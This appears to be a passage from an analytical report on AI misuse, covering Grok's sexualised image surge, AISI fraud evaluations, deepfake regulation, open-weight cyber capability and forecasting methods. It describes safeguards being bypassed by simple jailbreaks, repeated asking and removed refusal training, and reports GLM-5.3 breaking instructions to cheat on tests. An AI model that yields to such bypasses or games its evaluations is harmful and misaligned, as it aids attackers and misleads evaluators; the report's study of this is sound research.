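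Cheaper attacks should also change who becomes a victim. Suppose an attempted break-in costs $2,000 in skilled labour and leads to a ransom one time in 20. A small firm that would pay $10,000 is not worth attacking, because the attacker would lose an average of $1,500 per attempt. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the attacker would instead gain an average of $400. A large company that would pay $1 million was already worth attacking, and the saving only raises the average profit from $48,000 to $49,900. Anthropic expects this effect, writing that AI makes "previously marginal targets viable". Most additional victims would then be small organisations with weak defences, though much of the money might still come from large ones. Neither Google nor Anthropic has published counts of victims by size that could test this.

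Some attackers still work hard to reach difficult targets. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously stolen data from hotel booking companies attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, repeating a method that had worked against one of them. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all failed.

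## Access, safeguards and price: how much of a model's ability reaches attackers

The criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies wanted access to an existing model but never got it. Its accessible capability for the attacker was therefore zero, however good the model was at hacking.

Accessible capability can change while a model's ability stays the same. A company can make a feature usable with a single click, charge for it, train the model to refuse some requests, ban people who keep making them, or choose not to release the model. Misuse can therefore rise sharply in a month when no model improved.

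### Grok and one-click editing

xAI's chatbot Grok has an account on X, the social network that xAI owns. In late 2025 anyone on X could ask it to alter a photograph that somebody else had posted, and it would publish the result for everyone to see.

Software for undressing people in photographs was available before X added a feature for altering real photos. Cui and colleagues cite apps that do it for as little as six cents an image, and the news site 404 Media reported in May 2025 that Grok would do it on X (listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026). X introduced the feature on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok produced an estimated 3 million sexualized images including 23,000 of children* (2026) calls it a "one-click editing feature". On 31 December, Elon Musk,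 who runs xAI, posted a picture of himself in a bikini made with Grok.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. xAI may have improved the generator since May, but the surge coincided with the new feature and Musk's post, not with any known advance in the model. The IWF's jump in abuse videos, by contrast, followed the release of better generators.

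Many of the 4.4 million images were harmless. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to check 525,000 of them and estimated conservatively that 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted images of men and children, and estimated that there were 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January. It used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images. Of the sample, 12,995 were sexualised, and 101 of those probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

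With a sample that large, chance alone would shift the estimate of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. The definition of a sexualized image affects the estimate much more. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that it covers anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's joke image of himself would count. The Center also had neither the prompts nor the original photographs, so it could not tell whether an image showed a real person or whether that person had agreed to it.

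Two smaller samples of requests suggest that consent was often missing. The Guardian reports that a doctoral researcher in Dublin collected about 500 posts, and that nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit that investigates online abuse, gathered 1,625 requests from one hour on 7 January. According to CIR's *Grok’d*, 1,168 concerned women, and 98% of those were sexual. But CIR searched by keyword, which tends to pick out abusive requests, so its percentages cannot be applied to all 4.4 million images.

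### Musk's post as a rival explanation

X made editing easier and Musk publicised it within two days of each other, so the surge could owe more to publicity than to ease. The two totals allow a rough separation. The Center's 4.6 million includes 29 and 30 December and the 4.4 million does not, which leaves about 200,000 images for those two days. They also fall within the earlier nine-day period, so only about 110,000 of its images date from before the feature:

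| Period | Images | Images per day |
|---|---|---|
| 22–28 December, before the feature | about 110,000 | about 16,000 |
| 29–30 December, with the feature | about 200,000 | about 100,000 |
| 31 December–8 January, after Musk's post | 4.4 million | about 490,000 |

On these figures, daily use rose about sixfold with the feature and then another fivefold after the post. Both totals are rounded and the two teams may have counted differently, so the middle row is approximate. Use might also have kept growing without Musk, as more people noticed the feature. Still, publicity probably accounts for a good part of the surge, and each image also advertised the tool to everyone who saw it.

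Better evidence that ease mattered came after 8 January, when X restricted image creation through Grok's account to paying users. Conger and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the number of images. Publicity had not faded, because victims were protesting and several governments had begun investigations, and the model had not become any worse. But the restriction added more than a price. CIR points out that paying users are much easier to identify, so some may have stopped because they feared being caught.

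About a week later, X barred everyone from asking Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website stayed open, and CIR found that the website did not require a login. People could therefore still make the images in private, where nobody was counting them, so total misuse may have fallen by much less than the number of public images did.

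CIR also observes that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which had basic safeguards, were "far less visibly abused". Those tools could edit photographs too, which suggests that safeguards may explain the difference. However, they do not post their results on a social network, so outsiders would see less of any abuse.

### The same fraud put to 14 models

Fraud allows a more controlled comparison, because researchers can make identical requests to many models. Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with 14 language models in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026). Their requests covered romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft.

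The researchers divided each crime into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and wrote two prompts for each stage. A full test was therefore a conversation of 12 prompts. In one version the user admitted to planning a crime, and in the other the user gave an innocent reason, such as preparing a talk on security. The researchers also varied the imagined criminal's skill and tried some simple jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to switch off a model's safeguards. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded every answer on two scales that the researchers had developed with police and policy experts:

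| Score | Usable material | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal or no response | Refusal or no response |
| 2 | Generic information | About what a basic search would find |
| 3 | Drafts that still need work | Better organised than manual research |
| 4 | Material ready to use | Detailed guidance, including troubleshooting |
| 5–6 | Tools that carry out tasks | Novel insights or predictions |

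Most answers would have been little use to a criminal: 88.5% scored 1 or 2 for usable material, and 67.5% did for information. How much usable material a user got depended most on the model. When the user gave an innocent reason, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.45 for usable material, while Llama 3.1 8B Uncensored, a much smaller model retrained not to refuse, averaged 3.26. Larger and newer models did not generally score higher. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* concludes that "safety alignment, not capability level, determines misuse risk."

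That conclusion is too strong. Only two of the models were uncensored, and both were small. To measure the effect of capability, the researchers would have had to remove the safeguards from both weak and strong models, because a strong model's refusals hide what it could have done. Two of their results suggest that capability would have mattered. Among models that reason before they answer, longer reasoning was associated with more help. Hardly any answers scored 5 or 6, which Mai and colleagues attribute to the models' limited abilities.

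The figures in the paper also do not fit the claim in AISI's summary that nearly all the ready-to-use answers came from open-weight models with weak or missing safeguards. The two uncensored models scored 4 or more for usable material in 22.5% of their answers, compared with 5.6% overall. But they were only two of the 31 combinations of model and settings that the design implies, so they produced about a quarter of the answers that scored this high. The other models reached that level in about 4.4% of their answers. Removing the safeguards therefore seems to have made usable help about five times as likely, though a criminal who kept trying with an ordinary model would sometimes have got it too.

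Refusals are inconsistent. Mai and colleagues describe a model that refused a prompt in one run and answered it in another. As with the generator that garbled most of its receipts, someone who keeps trying may eventually succeed. A company can ban that person after a few attempts, but nobody can ban someone running an open-weight model at home. Giving an innocent explanation for a request also raised the average score for usable material by 0.86 points.

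The result matters for the claim that capability gaps shape misuse, but mainly on tasks where the gap has already closed. All 14 models could write a plausible message from a lonely engineer, so any difference in the help they gave must have come mostly from their safeguards. A small uncensored model will also accept a request to take over a company's network, but it will probably fail.

Accessible help leads to misuse only if somebody wants it. In *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office describes getting past the safeguards of the four most popular chatbots and obtaining help with planning violent attacks, but very few people appear to seek such help.

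### After a new law and a shutdown

X's restrictions made one tool harder to use. In spring 2025, people who share sexual deepfakes faced new obstacles to publishing them, though the tools for making them still worked. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for such material, closed after a company it depended on withdrew its service.

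Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined activity on three other sites between November 2024 and September 2025, including the image board that Cui and colleagues later studied. To account for growth unrelated to the law, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used a *synthetic control*, an artificial comparison built from other sections of the same site.

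The method compares the deepfake section with sections for ordinary pornography, which the events should not have affected. A program weights the ordinary sections so that their weighted average follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the events. For example, 60% of one section and 40% of another might almost match its weekly counts. The same weights are then used to estimate what the deepfake section's later counts would have been without the events, and the difference between the real counts and this estimate is the estimated effect. To see how often chance produces such a difference, the researchers repeated the analysis on each ordinary section, as if the law had targeted it.

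| Section | Difference in weekly posts | Chance of a result this extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Image board, requests | +3,294 | 1 in 10 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | +737 | 1 in 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1 in 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | more than 1 in 2 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 1 in 6 |

In the first three rows, the deepfake section stood out more than any other, so the probability is the lowest possible with so few sections to compare. For the image board, that probability is one in ten, which is still rather weak evidence.

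The increase in posts on Websites A and B is hard to explain by displacement from MrDeepfakes, although Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity mostly moved from one site to another. Their figures do show that activity did not collapse. But MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, while Websites A and B together gained about 840 a week, over six times as many. Even if MrDeepfakes was much busier than average near the end and all its users moved to these two sites, most of the new posts would probably have another source.

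Better tools are an obvious possible cause of the increase. The open-weight video generators of 2025 would have increased posts in the AI sections and left ordinary pornography unchanged, so a synthetic control made from ordinary pornography cannot separate that growth from the effect of a law. On Website A, the increase began in mid-March, well before either event. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a British deadline on 16 March, but improved generators would also fit the timing. The study ended only a few months after the law passed and found no sign that the sites were removing material, so it shows how people reacted to the prospect of enforcement more than to enforcement itself.

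Material removed from one site may also remain easy to obtain. Cui and colleagues found that users of the image board shared nearly all their sexually explicit custom models through a single archive. The original host had deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once, but all of them could still be downloaded.

The restrictions on Grok and the closure of MrDeepfakes may have had different results because they affected different kinds of users. Many Grok users had probably never looked for a deepfake tool, and requiring payment stopped many of them, at least in public. MrDeepfakes members had more reason to find another forum. If so, small obstacles mostly reduce casual misuse, and committed offenders go elsewhere.

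### How long a closed model stays ahead

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, monitoring and bans require control over access, and anyone with a copy can often undo the training that makes a model refuse. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, AISI got past the refusals by asking again. The most useful protection is therefore the delay before open-weight models can do what the best closed models already do.

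Researchers measure this delay by finding when a closed model first matched the best open-weight model on the same tests. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI had earlier estimated four to seven months for DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so these figures do not show that the gap has started to widen again. The delay also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at four months for general ability in May 2026.

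When models improve quickly, a delay of about half a year can mean a large difference in ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes an analysis by Lyptus Research, which measured hacking ability by how long a task would take a human expert. The best models had doubled the length of task they could complete every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were also about 5.7 months behind closed ones. An attacker with an open model could therefore complete tasks about half as long as those the best closed model could complete.

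Price matters more to an attacker with thousands of targets than to one with a single target. In AISI's tests, a long simulated break-in cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek did not get as far as the others. Any of these costs would be negligible to someone hoping for a large ransom. Trying 10,000 small firms would cost about $850,000 with Claude Opus and about $12,000 with DeepSeek, so the cheapest model may be worth using even if it fails much more often.

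### Claude Mythos Preview and the missing attackers

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws.

The head start lasted about four months. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, consider it similarly good at building attacks. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but others have found the same weakness in Z.ai's models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it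 didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks it was given by the non-profit SaferAI. Even before GLM-5.3 appeared, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that progress in open-weight models left little point in restricting Mythos. But four months is long enough to repair many flaws, though not to get every repair installed.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or the closely related Claude Fable between December 2025 and August 2026. All the attackers it described used weaker Claude models. Lack of demand probably doesn't explain this, since at least one criminal went to great lengths to reach an unreleased model.

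Limited access can explain the result for Mythos, which hardly any attackers could have used, but it cannot fully explain the result for Fable, which went on general sale in June. Anthropic's study of banned accounts covered 832 attackers in a year, which is equivalent to about 190 between Fable's release and the end of August. If attackers had used Fable a tenth as much as Claude models in general, and Anthropic had been equally good at spotting them, Anthropic should have found about 19 attackers using Fable.

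Anthropic favours safeguards as the explanation, and says they greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The tests by Fasano and colleagues support this as far as simple tricks go. An attacker whose requests Fable refuses can switch to a weaker Claude model that costs less and still does most of the work. The safeguards would then have kept attackers from using the best model, but not necessarily stopped their attacks.

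Detection is harder to assess, because the people most able to get past the safeguards may also be the best at making an attack look like ordinary security work. Anthropic's investigators found one misuse of these models, in which somebody copied a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, so at least one person with bad intentions had access and was noticed. The number of harmful requests that Fable refused would help show which explanation is right. Thousands of refusals would suggest that the safeguards were stopping attackers, while almost none would suggest that attackers had not tried or that Anthropic had not recognised them.

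The release of GLM-5.3 gives some idea of what would have happened if Anthropic had not restricted Mythos. A little over a month after that release, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that there was "little public evidence that much has changed" and that an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. A wave of serious flaws and reported hacks followed in October, including the PHP flaws that prompted hundreds of mostly useless attack programs. Lambert (2026) largely stands by the original view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admits to being nervous about it.

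Lambert's example is an attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 against the Firefox browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) puts the computing cost at about $1,000. The attack can steal files from anyone who opens a particular web page in a copy of Firefox that lacks the latest fix, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit that page.

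## Forecasting where misuse moves as models improve

To predict where misuse will go next, and when, a forecaster has to combine what criminals want, the hardest step in getting it, and the date when attackers get a tool that can do that step. A forecast based only on what GLM-5.3 can do would ignore the criminal's need to attract visitors to the web page that attacks Firefox. Criminals also wanted to steal files from strangers' computers long before a model could help, so a forecast based on demand alone would leave out the effect of GLM-5.3.

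### From a known demand to a dated prediction

The forecaster starts with acts that people already commit, attempt or request, because anyone starting from a list of new abilities can imagine endless harms that perhaps nobody wants to cause. Crime figures and forum requests are imperfect evidence of demand, but they are available before the capability is. The forecaster then splits each act into steps and looks for the bottleneck. For the rental fraudster, the bottleneck was the live video call, and the fraud became profitable only once about 15% of calls succeeded.

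The next task is to measure how reliably current models do that step under the attacker's conditions. A failure that the attacker can discard in private, such as a garbled receipt, matters much less than one on a live call. When a model has to do many steps alone, small differences in its reliability at each step lead to large differences in how often it completes the whole task. AISI tests models on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps. If the steps were independent and the model could not retry, a model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would complete 3% of its attacks, compared with 19% at 95% per step and 72% at 99%. A forecaster who sees steady progress on single steps should therefore expect completed attacks to increase suddenly. AISI's networks have no active defenders, so models will probably succeed there before they succeed against a well-protected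 company.

The forecaster then adds the delay before attackers can use the model. Suppose that in January the best face-replacement tool convinces applicants on 5% of calls, that this rate doubles every six months, and that the company behind the tool checks its customers carefully. The tool will reach 15% in mid-October. If downloadable tools are six months behind, fraudsters will have one that good the following April. The estimate is sensitive to the assumed rate of progress. If the success rate doubles every nine months instead, fraudsters will not have such a tool until that September.

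Defences and alternatives can still change the forecast. If banks start holding payments to new recipients in March, the better video call will make little difference. Fraudsters may also not use the tool if they can hire people to take the calls for less, as the company with the dating apps apparently could.

A forecast should be a dated statement that could turn out to be wrong. For example, the forecaster might give a 70% chance that rental frauds with a faked live call will double in the year after April, and a 40% chance that all rental fraud will rise by at least a fifth. The second prediction is included because the first could come true without any increase in fraud, if fraudsters only changed their methods.

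### Abuse video, receipts and network intrusions in hindsight

Applied to the past, the procedure gives reasonable answers for three kinds of misuse that did grow:

| Act | What people could have known | When attackers could use the capability | How misuse followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI abuse videos | Strong demand for other video; crude AI clips in early 2024 | Open-weight generators during 2025 | From 11 videos in one half-year to 1,286 in the next |
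| AI receipts | Busy template websites; garbled lettering in AI images | From 25 March 2025, and about a week later for free users | 14% to 30% of detected fakes after six months, 71% after 14 |
| AI work inside networks | Old demand for stolen data; models improving at long tasks | One group with its own software in 2025; downloadable software in 2026 | Several kinds of attacker by August 2026 |

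In early 2024 a forecaster could have identified the demand for abuse videos and seen that still images had already gone from crude to lifelike. Offenders still lacked a realistic video generator that they could run without supervision. Its release date was much harder to predict, and the gap closed in stages. The IWF describes convincing face-swaps before 2025, then simple clips made entirely by AI, and by the end of 2025 longer films with several scenes and generated sound.

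For receipts, the problem and a partial fix had been public since Liu and colleagues' work in 2022, but more than two years passed before ChatGPT could draw a usable receipt. Once it could, people had access almost immediately. If the AI-generated share of detected fakes rose steadily between AppZen's figures, it passed half around February 2026. A forecaster could have predicted this change of method correctly and still been wrong about total fraud, which probably grew much less.

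In the last case, measuring only the model would have misled a forecaster, because a commercial model could already do most of the work of a break-in by late 2025 but few attackers had the software to let it act alone. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues predicted that such software would make attacks far more autonomous and that work inside networks would become ordinary. Otto reports that by November Google had seen attackers use two freely available frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, against an American aerospace organisation and targets across Asia. The method took roughly a year to spread from one well-organised group to anyone who could install a program.

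This analysis is made in hindsight, and the table includes these three cases because misuse grew. Fluent English is a counterexample. In 2022 many people would have named clumsy writing as the main weakness of phishing emails. Chatbots removed that weakness, yet in the German university trial a generic AI email got no more clicks than one written by a person. If forecasters name 20 bottlenecks and misuse rises after AI removes six of them, they have been right 30% of the time, but a history that mentions only those six will include only their correct forecasts.

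### Forecasts that people made in advance

Forecasts published in advance are a fairer test, although most are vague. An early one, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, looked about five years ahead. They expected AI to replace the skilled labour that had limited tailored attacks, so that more people could carry out spear phishing and impersonation against more victims. They also imagined realistic fake videos of political leaders making inflammatory remarks.

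The prediction about labour was right, but too early. Fraudsters were using a cloned voice by 2019, within the five years. But human experts still far outperformed AI in the phishing trial published in 2023, and AI matched them only in the trial published in 2024. The political prediction was less accurate. Opinion manipulation was the most common goal in the press cases from 2023 and early 2024, so the fakes did appear. But the election deepfakes that Kapoor and Narayanan studied did little that cheap editing could not have done. Forecasters who worried about elections had treated making a fake as the main difficulty, but getting people to see and believe it was harder.

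Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *AI-enabled future crime*, asked 31 specialists to rank 20 possible crimes over the next 15 years by harm, profit, achievability and difficulty of prevention. These criteria cover much of the attacker's decision. The specialists put fake audio and video, tailored phishing and AI-written fake news in the group of greatest concern, and all three now appear regularly in records of misuse. That group also included driverless vehicles used as weapons, which are not among the tactics Marchal and colleagues found. Cyberattacks that learn from experience were only in the middle group. The list had no separate entry for sexual images, although people were already making sexual deepfakes when the specialists met.

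The IWF's warning about video was narrower and proved more accurate. In July 2024, when fully synthetic abuse videos were still crude, the IWF expected more lifelike ones to follow soon, as had happened with still images. The surge in these videos came within a year. More recently, the IWF warned that AI agents may let offenders build and maintain websites with less technical knowledge and make their networks harder to shut down. It describes this as a risk for "2026 and beyond", which sets no deadline for judging whether the warning was right. The IWF could make the warning testable by predicting how quickly sites will return after removal, which it could start measuring now, before agents become common.

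*Preparing for Threats to Come* (Greenberg, 2025), Google's forecast for 2026, published on 4 November 2025, predicted that attackers would move from using AI as an exception to using it as the norm at every stage of an attack. The forecast was right about the direction. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Google had found criminals and states increasingly using AI to automate and scale up their attacks. Whether AI is now the norm depends on its share of all attacks, which Google has not published. Most of the evidence for the forecast also comes from Google.

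Greenberg also predicted that targeted attacks on companies' AI systems would rise significantly and that phone fraud using cloned voices would grow faster. The main incident counts for 2026 don't list attacks on AI systems separately, and the FBI hasn't yet published its loss figures for the year. Another of Greenberg's predictions, that extortionists would concentrate on outside suppliers, has held up well but had little to do with AI. A ShinyHunters affiliate later focused on such suppliers.

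The forecast missed how quickly AI would move from helping attackers to running attacks. Greenberg discussed agents mainly as tools for defenders and as new systems companies would have to secure. The same month, Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in which Claude had done most of the work.

| Claim | Date | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will spread tailored phishing and impersonation | 2018 | Right, partly later than expected |
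| Fake videos of leaders will become a political weapon | 2018 | Fakes common, effect smaller than feared |
| Fake audio and video will be among the most worrying AI crimes | 2020 | Right so far |
| So will driverless vehicles used as weapons | 2020 | No sign yet, but the period runs to 2035 |
| AI abuse videos will soon be lifelike | July 2024 | Right within a year |
| Attackers will use AI as the norm | November 2025 | Probably right, but no share published |
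| Attacks on companies' AI systems will rise significantly | November 2025 | Unresolved |
| Cloned voices will increase phone fraud | November 2025 | Unresolved until the 2026 figures appear |
| AI agents may help abuse websites to spread | 2026 | Unresolved, with no deadline |

The successful forecasts mostly concern acts that people already wanted to commit and tools that already partly worked. Their success is encouraging for the procedure, but these are also the easiest predictions to make. Greenberg acknowledges that Google's forecasts rest on trends its staff can already see.

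None of these claims came with a probability, so they can't be graded with the Brier score, the usual way of comparing forecasters. A statement that a threat "may grow", for example, gives no number to grade. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

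### Estimating attackers, attempts and losses

In 2025, Murray and colleagues modelled cyberattacks to try to quantify how scores on hacking tests relate to real-world harm. Security specialists gave ranges for the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage, then estimated how these would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. The specialists took part in a Delphi study, in which experts see one another's reasoning and can revise their answers. Language models acting as experts supplied further estimates, but agreement among them should count for less than agreement among the specialists, because the models learned from much the same material.

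A computer then combines the ranges. It picks a value at random from each one, multiplies the values to get a yearly loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The technique is called Monte Carlo simulation, and its result is a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure. With invented numbers for one kind of attack, the inputs might be:

| Quantity | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
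| Attackers | 200 | 40 to 1,000 |
| Attempts by each in a year | 50 | 17 to 150 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| Loss per success | $20,000 | $5,000 to $80,000 |

Multiplying the middle estimates gives $4 million a year. If the errors are independent and each estimate is as likely to be several times too high as too low, the 90% range for the total runs from about $330,000 to $48 million. The average is higher than the middle figure, at nearly $13 million, because a few very bad combinations pull it up. A government planning for a typical year would want the middle figure, and an insurer covering many years would want the average.

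Better tests of what models can do would narrow this range only a little. If researchers knew the exact chance of success, the total would still lie between $370,000 and $44 million. Knowing the exact number of attackers would help more, narrowing the range to between $600,000 and $27 million. Murray and colleagues' specialists also disagreed least about the chance of success. AI companies mostly test what a model can do, but the largest uncertainty may be how many people will try to use it for attacks.

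Relative estimates are safer than absolute ones because errors in the baseline cancel out. If AI doubles both the number of attackers and their chance of success, losses rise fourfold whatever the starting point was. This result still depends on both doublings being right, but estimating relative change is probably the best use of such models at present.

Trend lines can be just as uncertain, though they seem more objective. In the Lyptus Research analysis that The Decoder describes, GPT-5.3 Codex, a model from February 2026, managed tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours when limited to two million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). With ten million tokens, it managed tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours. AISI estimates that its 32-step attack would take an expert about 20 hours. If the length of the tasks models can manage keeps doubling every 5.7 months, they will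 reach 20 hours around May 2027 based on the first figure, or around July 2026 based on the second. The assumption about how much computing an attacker buys therefore shifts the forecast by ten months.

### Did restricted hacking ability become public by November 2026?

One forecast can now be checked. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cyber capability, anyone should have been able to download a model with similar cyber ability between early October and early November.

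This version of the forecast relies on an estimate that nobody could have used in April. Epoch AI published the estimate of six to seven months on 16 October and based it on GLM-5.3, which was already public. In July, AISI's range of four to seven months implied a date between early August and early November. AISI did not make this forecast, and warned that its figures could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

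| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 |
| 24 July | Kimi K3 scores far below the leading American models in an exploit test |
| 25 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| 29 September | Anthropic reports that models comparable to Mythos have arrived |
| 16 November | Google reports an attack that AI ran from start to finish |

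Freely available models still trailed the top American models at hacking in July, although Uren wrote in June that they had closed the gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. In AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 before it stalled. In July, CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

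Then the gap narrowed within weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, four and a half months after the Mythos announcement. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 was comparable to Mythos at building exploits. By that standard, the capability arrived within the July range, but about six weeks earlier than a delay of six to seven months would suggest.

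The answer is less certain by a broader standard. Epoch AI's estimate matches GLM-5.3 with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos existed, if counted back from GLM-5.3's release, or with those of March or April if counted back from the estimate's publication. Epoch AI and Fasano and colleagues could both be right, because Epoch AI's index combines many hacking skills and Fasano and colleagues looked mainly at one. Even on that skill, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the model as near Mythos rather than equal to it.

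Test scores also need checking. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular saw the model break its instructions in some tests. The model succeeded at multistage attacks in separate tests, so the cheating doesn't explain those successes. An attacker doesn't care whether a model follows a test's rules, but a shortcut that worked in the test may not exist in a real network.

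The experiment by Ament and colleagues is closer to real conditions. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the fastest in 12 hours, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked the work. It failed against Chrome, although the team spent about as much on computing. The figure of $1,000 per attack leaves out preparation, and the team spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research, or at least $16,700 per version. A criminal could spend less by skipping the experiments or copying someone else's set-up, but the first attack would probably still cost far more than $1,000.

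Attackers have evidently begun to use models that nobody supervises. Otto reports that exploit_agent, the automated system that Google described in November, combined leading models with models running on local computers. The timing is close to the predicted period. But Otto doesn't say which local models the system used or whether they did the difficult part, so exploit_agent is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 in particular made a difference.

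Downloaded copies of GLM-5.3 can hardly have caused the August rise in Google's count of exploited zero-day flaws, which doubled to 22, because the model's weights were public for only the last week of that month. A forecaster who believes that easier exploit building has lasting effects could predict that the count will average more than 15 a month in the first half of 2027. A return to the 2025 average of eight a month would be good evidence that the effect was small or that defenders had caught up.

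The forecast of when the capability would spread did fairly well, but the most alarming forecasts of its consequences had not come true by the end of October. Lambert collected warnings from April, including the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written more cautiously that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe". By the end of October, emergency teams were overstretched and there had been a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert saw the trouble as mostly confined to companies that run large digital services, and noted that cryptocurrency firms had suffered huge thefts long before these models. However, two months is a short time in which to judge the effects of a capability that attackers are still learning to use.

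### Late forecasts, new acts and warnings that work

The procedure depends on knowing roughly when a model will manage the hardest step, and people have been bad at predicting that. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Progress in hacking surprised people too. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho), Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, put Mythos's ability to exploit flaws about seven months ahead of the trend.

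A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by tying the prediction to an event instead of a date. For example, the prediction might be that AI agents will appear in most large data thefts within a year of the first downloadable model that completes AISI's 32-step attack. Such a forecast stays useful even if the model arrives much sooner than expected, but it gives less warning. Anyone who waited until models could produce readable receipts before preparing for fake ones would have had almost no time before the public got access, and only a few months before the fakes became common.

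A forecast that starts from known demand will also miss acts that nobody could have wanted before the tools existed. For example, until recently there were no company AI systems to attack with hidden instructions. The IWF describes a less extreme example from 2025, websites that offer both sexual conversation with simulated child characters and image generation. The demand was old, but a forecaster working from counts of images and videos would probably not have thought of a chat service. Some of these acts can show up in requests before they show up in crime figures. It would also help to ask how each newly popular product could be abused, and to leave some probability for unlisted acts.

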